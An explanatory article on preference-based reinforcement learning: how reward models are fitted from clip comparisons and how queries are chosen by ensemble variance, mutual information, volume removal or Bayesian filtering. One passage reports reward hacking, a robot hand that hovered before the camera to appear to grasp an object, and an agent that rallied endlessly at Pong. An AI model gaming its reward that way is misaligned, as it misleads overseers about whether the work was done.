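# Choosing which clips people compare, and checking the reward model, in preference-based training

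## How an agent learns from comparisons of short clips

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent from people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot body, and learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A programmer writes the rule that calculates this reward. The preference-based version replaces that rule with a neural network called the reward model. People watch pairs of short clips of the agent and say which clip in each pair is better, the reward model learns to predict their answers, and the agent trains on the rewards that the model computes.

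The method suits tasks that people can judge more easily than they can specify or perform. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the examples of a household robot and a car on a busy city street, for which it is hard to say what a suitable reward function would look like. An agent can learn from demonstrations instead, but few people can demonstrate a gait for a robot whose body is nothing like theirs. Two research groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. The later term, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), at first meant much the same thing but now usually covers other kinds of feedback as well.

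In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. Most later work on choosing clips starts from their design.

### The training loop

The design has two networks, a policy and a reward model. The policy takes in what the agent currently observes and picks an action. The reward model takes in an observation and an action and returns a number, the predicted reward for that moment. On Atari games, the reward model takes in the last four frames of the screen instead. Both networks start out untrained, so at first the agent acts aimlessly and the predicted rewards are meaningless.

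As the policy acts, it produces a record of observations and actions. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total predicted reward. Meanwhile, a second process cuts clips of one to two seconds from the record and sends them to a person in pairs, called preference queries. Christiano and colleagues favoured pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed. The person sees the two clips side by side and chooses one of these answers: left is better, right is better, it's a tie, or can't tell. A third process refits the reward model to the answers collected so far and passes the updated model back to the policy.

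All of these steps run at the same time. The agent does not wait for a person, and the person does not have to be there all the time, which makes the method practical when the agent needs thousands of hours of play. The drawback is that the policy has to learn from rewards that change whenever the reward model does. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy-gradient algorithms, which had already worked on problems with shifting rewards.

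They also asked more questions early than late. On the simulated robots, a quarter of all comparisons used clips from the untrained policy, and the labelling rate then declined, reaching half its starting value after two million time steps. The early answers give the policy a sensible goal, and the later ones let the reward model adapt as the agent reaches situations that no one has yet judged. With paid contractors, the schedule held only roughly because people worked at uneven speeds.

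### From answers to a reward

The person never gives a number, so the reward model has to get its numbers from choices. The link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons. Let R(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the time steps of clip A, and R(B) the same for clip B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

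Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

Fitting the reward model means changing its weights until these probabilities agree with the recorded answers as well as possible. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison it is

$$L = -\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) - \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)$$

where the two weights μ record the answer: 1 and 0 if the person chose A, 0 and 1 if the person chose B. The total loss is the sum over all comparisons in the database.

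Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 3.0 over clip A and 2.0 over clip B. The difference is 1.0, so the formula gives a probability of 0.731 that the person prefers A. The loss is −log 0.731, or 0.313, if the person chooses A, and −log 0.269, or 1.313, if they choose B. Training then raises the difference if the person chose A and lowers it if they chose B. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the difference equals the error in the prediction, which is 0.269 after the expected answer, A, and 0.731 after the surprising one, B.

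A tie sets both weights to one half. In the example, this gives a loss of 0.813, and training moves the two sums closer together because the loss for a tie is lowest when the model predicts even odds. If the person answers "can't tell", the program discards the pair without training on it. In the instructions to contractors for the pendulum task, two pendulums that have both fallen over are a tie, while a pendulum that has swung off the edge of the screen is a "can't tell".

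People also sometimes press the wrong key. The plain Bradley-Terry formula makes such a mistake almost impossible when the gap between two clips is large. With a gap of 10, it gives a preference for the lower-scoring clip a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake adds about 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are uniformly random. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 times the Bradley-Terry value plus 0.05, which keeps it between 0.05 and 0.95 and limits the loss from any one answer to about 3.0.

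| Person's answer (sums 3.0 and 2.0) | Loss, plain formula | Loss, assuming 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.313 | 0.345 |
| Tie | 0.813 | 0.788 |
| B is better | 1.313 | 1.231 |

The learned rewards have no natural zero. Because the two clips are equally long, adding the same constant to the reward at every time step raises both sums by the same amount and leaves every predicted probability unchanged. This is harmless as long as episodes have a fixed length. But if the agent can end an episode early, a constant bonus per step encourages it to continue, and a constant penalty encourages it to stop. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that comparisons of summed reward may then fail to identify the right reward function. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their tasks for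 a different reason: ending an episode when the robot falls over already reveals that falling is bad.

Christiano and colleagues call the scale of the rewards arbitrary, which is true for the policy because doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The scale does affect how well the reward model fits people's choices. Doubling the sums in the example to 6.0 and 4.0 raises the predicted probability that a person picks the better clip from 0.731 to 0.881, so under Bradley-Terry the scale reflects how consistently people choose that clip. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that answers with this particular kind of noise carry information about the size of reward differences, whereas error-free answers reveal only the order. In practice, the training program rescales the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed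 standard deviation (1 on the robot tasks and 0.05 on Atari) before the policy receives them. The reinforcement learning algorithm has settings, such as a bonus for keeping actions varied, that work properly only when rewards are roughly the expected size.

A more serious assumption is that a clip is worth the sum of the rewards at each moment, which ignores the state in which the clip ends. Knox and colleagues give the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash but has not yet lost any reward. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape and loses a little reward. The first clip has the higher summed reward, but they suspect that most people would prefer the second. When they collected real preferences in a grid-world task, a model based on regret, meaning how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones, predicted the answers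 better than one based on summed reward.

The sum is still widely used despite this, mostly because it is simple and so much research already depends on it. *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a way to do without a reward model, still describes it as the assumption in most of the literature. Researchers can also try to change how people judge clips instead of changing the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that training people to judge by a given rule brought their answers close to it, and that rewording the question helped in some settings. In a follow-up experiment, where people had to apply their training in a new domain, their answers did not conform to one of the rules, perhaps because the exercise was too tiring. The 2017 contractors were given a similar instruction, to judge only events "you actually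 witness in the clip", which steers them towards adding up what happened rather than guessing what comes next.

Language-model training uses the same method on pairs of responses to one prompt. A person picks the better response, and the reward model gives each whole response a single score instead of summing rewards over time steps. The formula and loss are the same. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes them as a useful approximation of human preferences and "not a law of nature".

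### Synthetic teachers

Much of the evidence about choosing clips comes from experiments that use a synthetic teacher instead of people. A synthetic teacher is a program that has access to the task's true reward, such as the game score, and immediately answers each query by picking the clip that earned more of it. The agent is never given that reward. Researchers can run hundreds of training runs this way and then measure the agent's true return, which is the total true reward it collects in an episode. They could not measure this if the goal existed only in a person's mind.

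*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, uses a perfect simulated teacher and others with one human weakness each. One flips 10% of its answers. Another draws its answers at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it often errs on close pairs. A short-sighted one gives more weight to the end of the clip. Others declare a tie when the clips are nearly equal, or skip the query when neither clip shows anything worth rewarding. The two leading algorithms tested did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did poorly with the two teachers that could give wrong answers. On a hard four-legged walking task, ties and skipped queries were more useful than a perfect teacher's forced choice on every pair. A method tested only with perfect teachers may therefore look better than it would with people.

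### What the 2017 experiments needed

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, averaging 3 to 5 seconds per pair. On most of the robotics tasks, 700 human labels were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as useful as synthetic labels and equally useful. The exception was the four-legged Ant robot, where human labels clearly worked better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer an upright robot, which turned out to be a helpful hint.

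Atari was harder, but with 5,500 human labels the agents improved on most games, usually performing about as well as with the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. In Enduro, a racing game, agents trained on human labels did better than agents trained on the true score. An agent exploring at random seldom manages to pass another car, but people rewarded any progress towards passing one. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, and the short clips may have been confusing. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, so small differences between human and synthetic labels deserve little weight.

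In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, a task with no standard reward, from about 900 queries that one of the researchers answered in less than an hour. The agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience during this training, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

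### Why labels are scarce

Those figures show that human labelling is the bottleneck, since a computer can produce simulated experience overnight, while every label takes a few seconds of somebody's attention. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour for 5,000 Atari labels cost about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, against about 25 dollars for computing, and concluded that further savings on labels were already bringing diminishing returns. But three of the same authors, Leike, Martic and Legg, wrote in *Learning through human feedback* (2017) that the number of pairs would have to come down before the method could suit real-world problems. Later experience supports them, at least where the judgements need skill. For language models, Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives about 500,000 dollars as the price of a smaller data contract. In robotics, *Reducing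 Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) has a vision-language model produce many of the labels, to save the expensive queries for where they matter.

Some labels also change the reward model more than others. If the model already gives one clip a 99% chance of being preferred, and the person does prefer it, the label barely changes the model. The comparison still takes the person the same few seconds as one that would have changed the model a lot. Anyone running this kind of training therefore has to decide which pairs are worth a person's time.

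The other difficulty is that people see very little of the agent's behaviour, around 0.1% by Leike and colleagues' estimate. The reward model extrapolates to the rest, and the policy is trained to maximise the reward it predicts. In one of their runs, after human feedback had stopped early, an agent playing Pong settled into hitting the ball back and forth endlessly instead of trying to win the point. People can also misjudge what they do see. OpenAI reports that a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it only looked as if it were grasping it. In both cases the predicted reward can be high while the agent fails at the task. The people in charge therefore need another way to tell when the learned reward has gone wrong, because the agent's only reported score comes from the reward model itself.

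## What makes a comparison informative

A comparison is informative if the answer is likely to narrow down which reward function the person has in mind. The training program has to estimate this before anyone answers, using only the predictions of reward models fitted to earlier answers. A single reward model is not enough, because its prediction doesn't show why it is uncertain. Suppose it gives a 50% chance that a person will prefer the left clip to the right one. The clips may be about equally good, so another answer would add little. Or the person may have a clear preference that the model has had too little data to learn, so an answer would be informative.

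These situations correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, define aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible randomness in the process that generates the data, and epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce. Researchers usually tell them apart by training several reward models on the same answers. If the models all fit those answers but make different predictions for a new pair, the answers collected so far are not enough to determine the prediction for that pair.

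Researchers have turned this idea into several measures. In the formulas below, n is the number of reward models, p_i is model i's predicted probability that the person prefers the left clip, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities.

### Variance across an ensemble

The 2017 design of Christiano and colleagues picks the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most. The program goes through these steps:

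1. Draw a separate training set for each ensemble member by sampling from the database of answers with replacement, until the sample is as large as the database. Some answers then appear several times and others not at all.
2. Fit each member to its own sample.
3. Cut a large number of pairs of clips from the agent's latest behaviour.
4. Compute every member's prediction for every pair.
5. Send the person the pairs with the highest variance across members.

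The variance is the average squared distance from the mean prediction:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - \bar{p})^2$$

This variance is computed over the predicted answers rather than the predicted rewards, which matters because rewards have no natural zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for language reward models, warns that constant offsets between ensemble members can produce large but meaningless standard deviations. Its ensembles therefore include a penalty that keeps each member's rewards centred on zero.

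Christiano and colleagues call their variance rule a "crude approximation". They would have preferred to choose questions by the expected value of the information in the answer. They also found that the rule made results worse on some tasks.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. For a choice between two clips it is

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

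which reaches its maximum of 0.693 (one bit) when p is 0.5 and falls to 0.056 when p is 0.99. The simplest rule asks about the pair with the highest H(p̄), the entropy of the average prediction. This avoids questions whose answers are nearly certain, and it works even with a single reward model. But H(p̄) measures total uncertainty, which mixes the aleatoric and epistemic kinds.

Mutual information separates them by subtracting the average entropy of the individual members:

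$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i)$$

The subtracted term is the unpredictability that would remain if we knew which member was right, so it represents the aleatoric part. The remainder comes from not knowing which member is right.

Suppose an ensemble has three members. For pair A, all three predict a probability of 0.5. For pair B, they predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Measure | Pair A (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Pair B (0.1, 0.5, 0.9) |
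|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.693 | 0.448 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.245 |
| Variance across members | 0 | 0.107 |
| Expected volume removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average prediction is 0.5 for both pairs, so entropy ranks them equally. But the ensemble members all predict about 0.5 for pair A, while for pair B one member gives the left clip a high probability and another gives the right clip a high probability. Unlike entropy, mutual information and variance can distinguish a pair that nobody could answer reliably from a pair that the existing data leave open.

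The gain from asking about pair B also appears in the probabilities of the ensemble's members. The three members can serve as equally likely hypotheses about the person's reward function, each with a probability of one third. If the person prefers the left clip, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability it gave to that answer, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The new probabilities are 0.067, 0.333 and 0.600. The entropy over the three hypotheses falls from 1.099 to 0.853, and this drop of 0.245 equals the mutual information. The opposite answer reverses the order of these probabilities and gives the same drop. Either answer about pair A leaves all three probabilities at one third.

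Variance splits in a similar way, and *RewardUQ* gives both versions. The total variance of the answer, p̄(1 − p̄), is the variance of p_i across members plus the average of p_i(1 − p_i). For pair B, the total of 0.25 is 0.107 from disagreement plus 0.143 from randomness in the answers. For pair A, all of the variance comes from randomness in the answers.

Variance and mutual information usually favour the same kinds of pairs, but they can rank them differently. When disagreement is small, mutual information is roughly the variance divided by 2p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average prediction, so the same variance gives higher mutual information when p̄ is close to 0 or 1. For example, predictions of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 have the same variance as predictions of 0.01, 0.11 and 0.21, about 0.007, but the mutual information is 0.013 for the first set and 0.041 for the second. This is because the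 second set implies a wider range of reward differences between the clips. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60 imply reward differences of −0.4 and 0.4, while 0.01 and 0.21 imply −4.6 and −1.3.

### Volume removal

An older measure, used in robotics, is the volume a query removes from the space of possible reward functions. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose each query to maximize this volume. In this line of work, the reward is usually a weighted sum of a few hand-picked features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars, so each possible reward function is a point in a space of weights. If people never made mistakes, an answer would rule out every point on one side of a plane through that space, and the best question would cut the remaining volume in half. On a simulated driving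 task, their method converged on the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their queries.

Real answers are noisy, so no single answer rules out a reward function. The method instead multiplies the probability of each reward function by the probability of the answer under that function, as in the Bayesian update above, but measures how much total probability is lost before rescaling. For pair B, the three hypotheses have 0.033, 0.167 and 0.300 left, a total of 0.5, so the answer has removed 0.5. For pair A, each has 0.167 left, so the total is again 0.5, even though the program has learned nothing from the answer.

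In general, the expected volume removed by a question with two answers is

$$V = 1 - \bar{p}^2 - (1-\bar{p})^2 = 2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$$

With two answers, volume removal depends only on the average prediction and is largest when that average is 0.5. It therefore ranks pairs in the same order as the entropy of the average prediction and has the same fault.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that showing a person the same clip twice maximizes the expected volume removed. Every possible reward function gives identical clips equal rewards, so it predicts a probability of 0.5 for each. The mutual information for this question is zero, the lowest possible value. Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal has worked in practice only because the search for the best question tends to get stuck before it reaches the true optimum, at questions that are often more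 useful.

The fault comes entirely from noise. If answers were error-free, every p_i would be 0 or 1 and each member's own entropy would be zero. Variance, entropy, volume removal and mutual information would then all be highest for the question that divides the hypotheses most evenly.

Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal and mutual information on four simulated tasks: a simple linear system, driving, tossing objects into baskets, and reaching with a robot arm. They drew 100 reward functions at random and had a program answer the questions noisily. On all four tasks, choosing questions by mutual information brought the learned weights closer to the true ones for the same number of questions. Adding an "about equal" answer stopped identical clips from being optimal for volume removal and improved its results, but mutual information still did better. Mutual information also tends to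 favour questions that people find easier to answer. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) replaces volume removal with mutual information for these reasons.

All of these rules are greedy, meaning they pick the best next question without planning the ones after it. Finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable in general. For mutual information, Bıyık and colleagues show that with a finite set of candidate questions, the greedy rule collects at least 95% of the information in the best possible sequence after about three times as many questions. Because information has fixed units, a programmer can also set the least information that would justify asking each question. The program should stop once no remaining question is expected to yield that much.

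Mutual information still does not measure how useful an answer is to the agent. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) notes that mutual information and volume removal both aim to reduce uncertainty about the reward function. Some of that uncertainty makes no difference to behaviour. For example, an answer can reveal a lot about the scale of the rewards, which has no effect on the best policy. Partly for this reason, the expected value of information, which Christiano and colleagues prefer, is a different and more demanding criterion.

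### Whether disagreement tracks error

Variance and mutual information are zero whenever the ensemble members agree, even if they are all wrong. Choosing comparisons by disagreement therefore works only if the members tend to disagree where they are wrong.

There are reasons to doubt that they do. Ensembles often have only about five members, because each one is another network to train. The members usually have the same architecture, so they are likely to generalise in similar ways. They also learn from overlapping data. Sampling with replacement gives each member about 63% of the distinct answers in the database, and any two members share about 40% of the database. For behaviour unlike anything people have judged, the training data do nothing to push the members' predictions apart, so any differences depend largely on each member's random starting weights.

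Gleave and Irving tested the link between disagreement and error on language models. They used human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, with about 93,000 available for training. They started each ensemble member from the same pre-trained language model, gave it a new, randomly initialised final layer, and trained the whole network on the comparisons. To make the members differ further, they randomly weighted each comparison 0 or 2, separately for each member.

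They first let the ensemble choose which comparisons to learn from. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one that looked most informative, up to a total of 4,096. They tried the variance rule, a rule that picks the comparison whose predicted outcome is closest to even odds (equivalent to maximum entropy), and Thompson sampling, which picks one ensemble member at random and selects the item to which it gives the highest reward. None of these improved accuracy significantly over choosing at random.

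The entropy rule's failure was unsurprising, because aleatoric uncertainty varied a lot between comparisons and was often large enough to obscure epistemic uncertainty. The rule therefore favoured pairs on which people's answers were close to random. The variance rule should have avoided this problem, so its failure could mean that the ensemble's disagreement was a poor predictor of its errors, or that all the comparisons were about equally informative.

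To find out, Gleave and Irving needed the true probability of each answer, which human labels do not provide. They trained one reward model on the full dataset and used it as an artificial labeller, or oracle. They then trained ensembles on a smaller set of labels sampled from the oracle's probabilities. For each comparison, they measured the ensemble's error as the difference between its predicted probabilities and the oracle's, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Finally, they checked whether the comparisons with the highest variance also had the largest errors.

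Variance was only weakly related to error. Their rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orderings matched perfectly, was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. Squaring the higher figure gives 0.13, so variance accounted for at most about 13% of the variation in error. If the two quantities follow a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, then of two comparisons picked at random, the one with the higher variance also has the larger error about 62% of the time with 42 members and about 58% with three, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger language models helped slightly, but giving the members different data made no statistically significant difference.

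The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated. When they gave a summary a 70% chance of winning, people preferred that summary about 70% of the time. Good calibration therefore does not show that a reward model is suitable for choosing comparisons, because a model can correctly predict how often it will be wrong overall without identifying the pairs where more data would help.

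Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pre-trained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the network stays close to its starting point, but this also keeps the members alike. They suggest training several separate language models instead, or using ensembles with thousands of members. They tested only summarisation and picked from existing comparisons, which may hide some of the benefit of choosing. The suspected cause does not apply to the robot and Atari experiments in which researchers train every reward model from scratch, although the members of those ensembles still share data and architecture.

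More recent results for language models support the idea that the starting point matters. *RewardUQ* compares two kinds of ensemble with two methods that derive uncertainty from a single trained model. No method is best throughout, and the choice of method matters less than the language model's size and earlier training. Methods that add small output layers to a frozen language model do much better when that model has already been trained as a reward model. The score used is higher for confident correct predictions and lower for confident wrong ones, so some of the improvement may come from greater accuracy rather than better uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* also does not test whether the estimates lead to better questions.

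Good uncertainty estimates may not be enough either. In *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, Clarke (2019) investigated why the variance rule had given mixed results in 2017, considering explanations such as the choice of measure and the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Clarke concluded that the benefit depends on two features of the task: how many answers a good reward model needs, and how often the agent produces informative behaviour.

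### A Bayesian alternative to ensembles

An ensemble represents uncertainty with a handful of separately trained networks. Bayesian methods instead keep a probability distribution over the reward model's weights, update it after each answer, and draw as many plausible reward models from it as they need. This is easy for the linear rewards in Bıyık and colleagues' experiments, which have only a few weights. It is harder for a neural network, which has thousands of weights or more, because a full description of the uncertainty has to include how every weight varies with every other.

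*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) makes the problem smaller by letting the weights vary in only 200 directions. Even a small reward network like the paper's, with two hidden layers of 64 units, has more than 4,000 weights, so the full table of covariances would need over 16 million entries. With 200 directions, the table needs 40,000.

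The PreferenceEKF method first trains the network briefly on eight labelled comparisons and saves 200 snapshots of the weights along the way. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, then extracts the main directions in which the weights moved. The method assumes that the right weights can be reached from the final snapshot by moving along these directions, and it starts with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the possible positions. Random directions also work if there are enough of them, and they require no labelled data at the start.

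To choose a question, the program draws 100 reward models from the distribution and computes the mutual information for the candidate pairs. It updates the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, which engineers use to track hidden quantities, such as a vehicle's position, from noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantities are the weights, and the measurement is the person's answer. The filter predicts the answer and shifts the weights in proportion to the difference between the prediction and the actual answer. It also narrows the distribution along the combinations of weights that the answer gives information about. The relation between weights and answers is curved, so the filter uses a straight-line approximation around its current estimate. Each update needs only the latest answer, while an ensemble has to train again on all the answers so far.

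As a side effect of the approximation, the size of an update depends on the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve, which is 0.25 at even odds but only about 0.01 when the model gives one clip a 99% chance of being preferred. An answer that contradicts a confident prediction therefore has little influence. This limits the damage from accidental wrong answers, but it would also make the model's confident mistakes slow to correct.

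Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 datasets of recorded behaviour from simulated tasks, including running robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. A synthetic teacher answered 60 queries about clips of 50 time steps, with an error rate of roughly 5 to 15%. Zhou and Biyik scored each reward model by its log-likelihood on 3,000 other comparisons, which is higher when the model gives more probability to the recorded answers. The table shows differences in the normalised area under the learning curve, so a method does better if it learns faster or ends with a higher score. All methods chose their queries by mutual information.

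| Method | Gain over its own random questions | PreferenceEKF's lead over it |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 (p = 0.077) | – |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |
| Dropout: one network with parts switched off at random | −0.02 (p = 0.825) | 0.25 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace approximation: a Gaussian fitted around the trained weights | 0.04 (p = 0.011) | 0.21 (p < 0.001) |
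| Markov chain Monte Carlo: random sampling of the last layer's weights | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 0.01 (p = 0.064) |

PreferenceEKF clearly beat the five-member ensemble and still led when both methods used only five reward models. It was roughly five times as fast as the ensemble. Its active runs took about 12 minutes, compared with 355 for the Laplace approximation and 780 for Markov chain Monte Carlo, the only method with similar accuracy. In a smaller calibration test on one task, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error, while the ensemble did slightly better on a score that combines calibration and accuracy.

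The ensemble did worse partly because it was small. In a scaling test with three runs per setting, its final log-likelihood rose from −0.518 with five networks to −0.308 with 100, while PreferenceEKF stayed between −0.22 and −0.29 at every size. Giving each clip a 50% chance of being preferred would score −0.693. The ensemble's improvement fits Gleave and Irving's finding that disagreement becomes a better guide to error as ensembles grow. PreferenceEKF's practical advantage is that it can draw 100 reward models without training 100 networks.

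However, PreferenceEKF did almost as well with random questions as with chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant, so most of its advantage does not come from choosing questions. The ensemble did gain a lot from choosing. PreferenceEKF's reward models were more accurate, but the policies trained on the different methods' rewards performed about equally well. The clearest support for mutual information is that it worked best overall among the selection rules, followed by disagreement and then entropy. PreferenceEKF and Markov chain Monte Carlo did no better with disagreement or entropy than with random questions.

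PreferenceEKF also needs careful tuning of its three noise settings, because poor choices make it overfit to a few answers or barely learn. The computation needed for an update grows with the cube of the size of the observations, so for image-based tasks Zhou and Biyik first had to compress each clip into a short list of numbers. They leave open whether the approach can work for reward models as large as those used for language models.

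When Zhou and Biyik replaced the synthetic teacher with crowd-sourced human labels, none of the five methods predicted the answers well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. They think this is probably because the labels came from several people with different preferences. A Gaussian distribution has a single peak, so it cannot represent two groups of people who want different things.

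## Whether a person can answer the question

A query is answerable if the person watching the clips can tell which one they prefer. This depends on the person and the clips, whereas informativeness depends on what the reward model has already learned. A pair that the reward model is uncertain about may therefore be easy for a person to judge, or impossible for anyone to judge.

Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the difference with a household robot learning how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate. The speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. A program that tries to rule out half of the possibilities might ask the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. The correct answer would rule out half the range, but the owner can't tell those two speeds apart.

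Mutual information partly solves this problem, because it subtracts the person's own expected uncertainty about the answer. However, the program calculates that uncertainty from a formula, and under Bradley-Terry a question is hard only when the two clips have similar rewards. People also have trouble when clips are too short to follow or when important details are easy to miss. Pairs with these problems can have high mutual information and still get unreliable answers.

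### What people find hard to compare

People make more mistakes when the difference in reward is small. In *S-EPOA* (2024), people watched pairs of clips and picked the one that better followed an instruction, such as to run as fast as possible. Their answers matched the true reward less often when the two clips were closer in true reward. *S-EPOA* warns that the problem can be particularly severe when the program looks for informative queries. One likely reason is that when the predicted odds for a pair are near even, the two clips are often nearly equal.

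A person who can't see a difference may say so or may guess, and *DAPPER* (2025) measures the two separately. Its participants judged which of two robot behaviours came closer to a given target posture, so differences in taste could not affect the result. The experiment recorded how often they called the behaviours indistinguishable and how often they were right when they chose one. The paper used these results to set the thresholds for the automatic labels in its other experiments.

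Clips can be hard to compare for reasons other than similarity. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, asked 12 people to each compare 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm picks up a can and puts it in a bin. Participants took 15.4 minutes on average, or about 26 seconds per pair, compared with 3 to 5 seconds for the short clips used in 2017. They overlooked less obvious details and had trouble deciding what to judge by. One first thought that the robot must never knock a can over, but changed his priorities after seeing it pick up a fallen can. His earlier and later answers therefore followed different standards, and measuring the clips alone would not detect this.

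Lyu and colleagues responded with an interface that marks key moments in each video, highlights unusual features, and starts with varied pairs to help people settle on criteria. In a study of 42 people who each labelled 105 pairs, those who used it were more consistent than those with an ordinary interface, and their mental workload was not significantly higher. They also took significantly longer, which uses up some of the time that choosing questions is supposed to save.

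### How long a clip should be

Clip length affects both how much a person can understand and how much the reward model learns from each answer. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. A longer clip shows more of what happened, but the person still gives only one answer, and the reward model has to infer which of the many frames led to it.

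Making clips very short saved little time, because people still needed a while to understand the situation. For longer clips, the time they took grew roughly linearly with the length of the clip. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips in this linear range, and settled on 1.5 seconds for the simulated robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari.

In the 2017 experiments, the researchers also tried comparing single moments on the robot tasks. Performance was much worse, and they estimated that matching the results from clips would have taken significantly more comparisons. A synthetic teacher gave these answers, so human confusion can't explain the loss. A single moment contains less information about the reward. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. The 2017 experiments collected about 100 times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time, so each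 comparison took less than a tenth as long.

The right clip length probably differs between tasks. In the Atari game Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour, agents trained on human labels failed to get past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that confusing clips may be the reason. Agents trained on synthetic labels eventually came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning, which supports this explanation because it shows that clips of this length can train the reward model well enough when the labels are correct.

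The evidence is thin because there was only one run with human labels, and the researchers mention other possible causes of the weak Atari results, such as disagreement between contractors. They don't report trying longer clips on Qbert. They anticipated some confusion, since contractors had to play each game for five minutes before labelling it. But the instructions asked people to avoid answering "can't tell" unless they were truly confused, which may have led some to guess when they were unsure.

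### When ties are worth having

A selection rule that asks harder questions, and so gets more ties, can still lead to better agents. Lee and colleagues found this with a synthetic teacher on Quadruped, their four-legged walking task. With 2,000 queries, choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty led to more ties than other methods, but the agents got higher returns. The other methods received more definite answers, all of them correct.

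This teacher declares a tie when the true rewards of two clips differ by less than 10% of the current policy's average reward over a clip of that length, so the threshold rises as the agent improves. For example, if the agent averages 600 points in a 1,000-step episode, a 50-step clip is worth 30 points on average, and any difference below 3 points counts as a tie.

Lee and colleagues think uncertain queries give the reward model a lot of information. A tie can do this when the model wrongly expects a clear winner, because it shows that the two clips are worth about the same. But their experiment doesn't separate the value of the ties from the value of the definite answers that the same rule obtained. Bıyık and colleagues tested the value of ties more directly by comparing learning with "about equal" answers to learning with those answers discarded. Using them improved learning on three of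 four tasks and made little difference on the fourth, again with simulated users. Christiano and colleagues also considered ties useful, as long as they are not too common.

The result on Quadruped may not hold for tired or careless people. A tie from this teacher is always true, while a tired person may stop looking for the tie button and pick a side. Suppose two clips are equally good but the reward model gives the left one a 90% chance of being preferred. A tie pushes this prediction down with a strength of 0.4, the difference between 0.9 and 0.5. If the person guesses instead, half of the guesses push it down with a strength of 0.9 and half push it up with a strength of 0.1. The average is still a downward push of 0.4, so random guesses work like noisy ties, and the noise would average out over enough labels but may not over only a few hundred.

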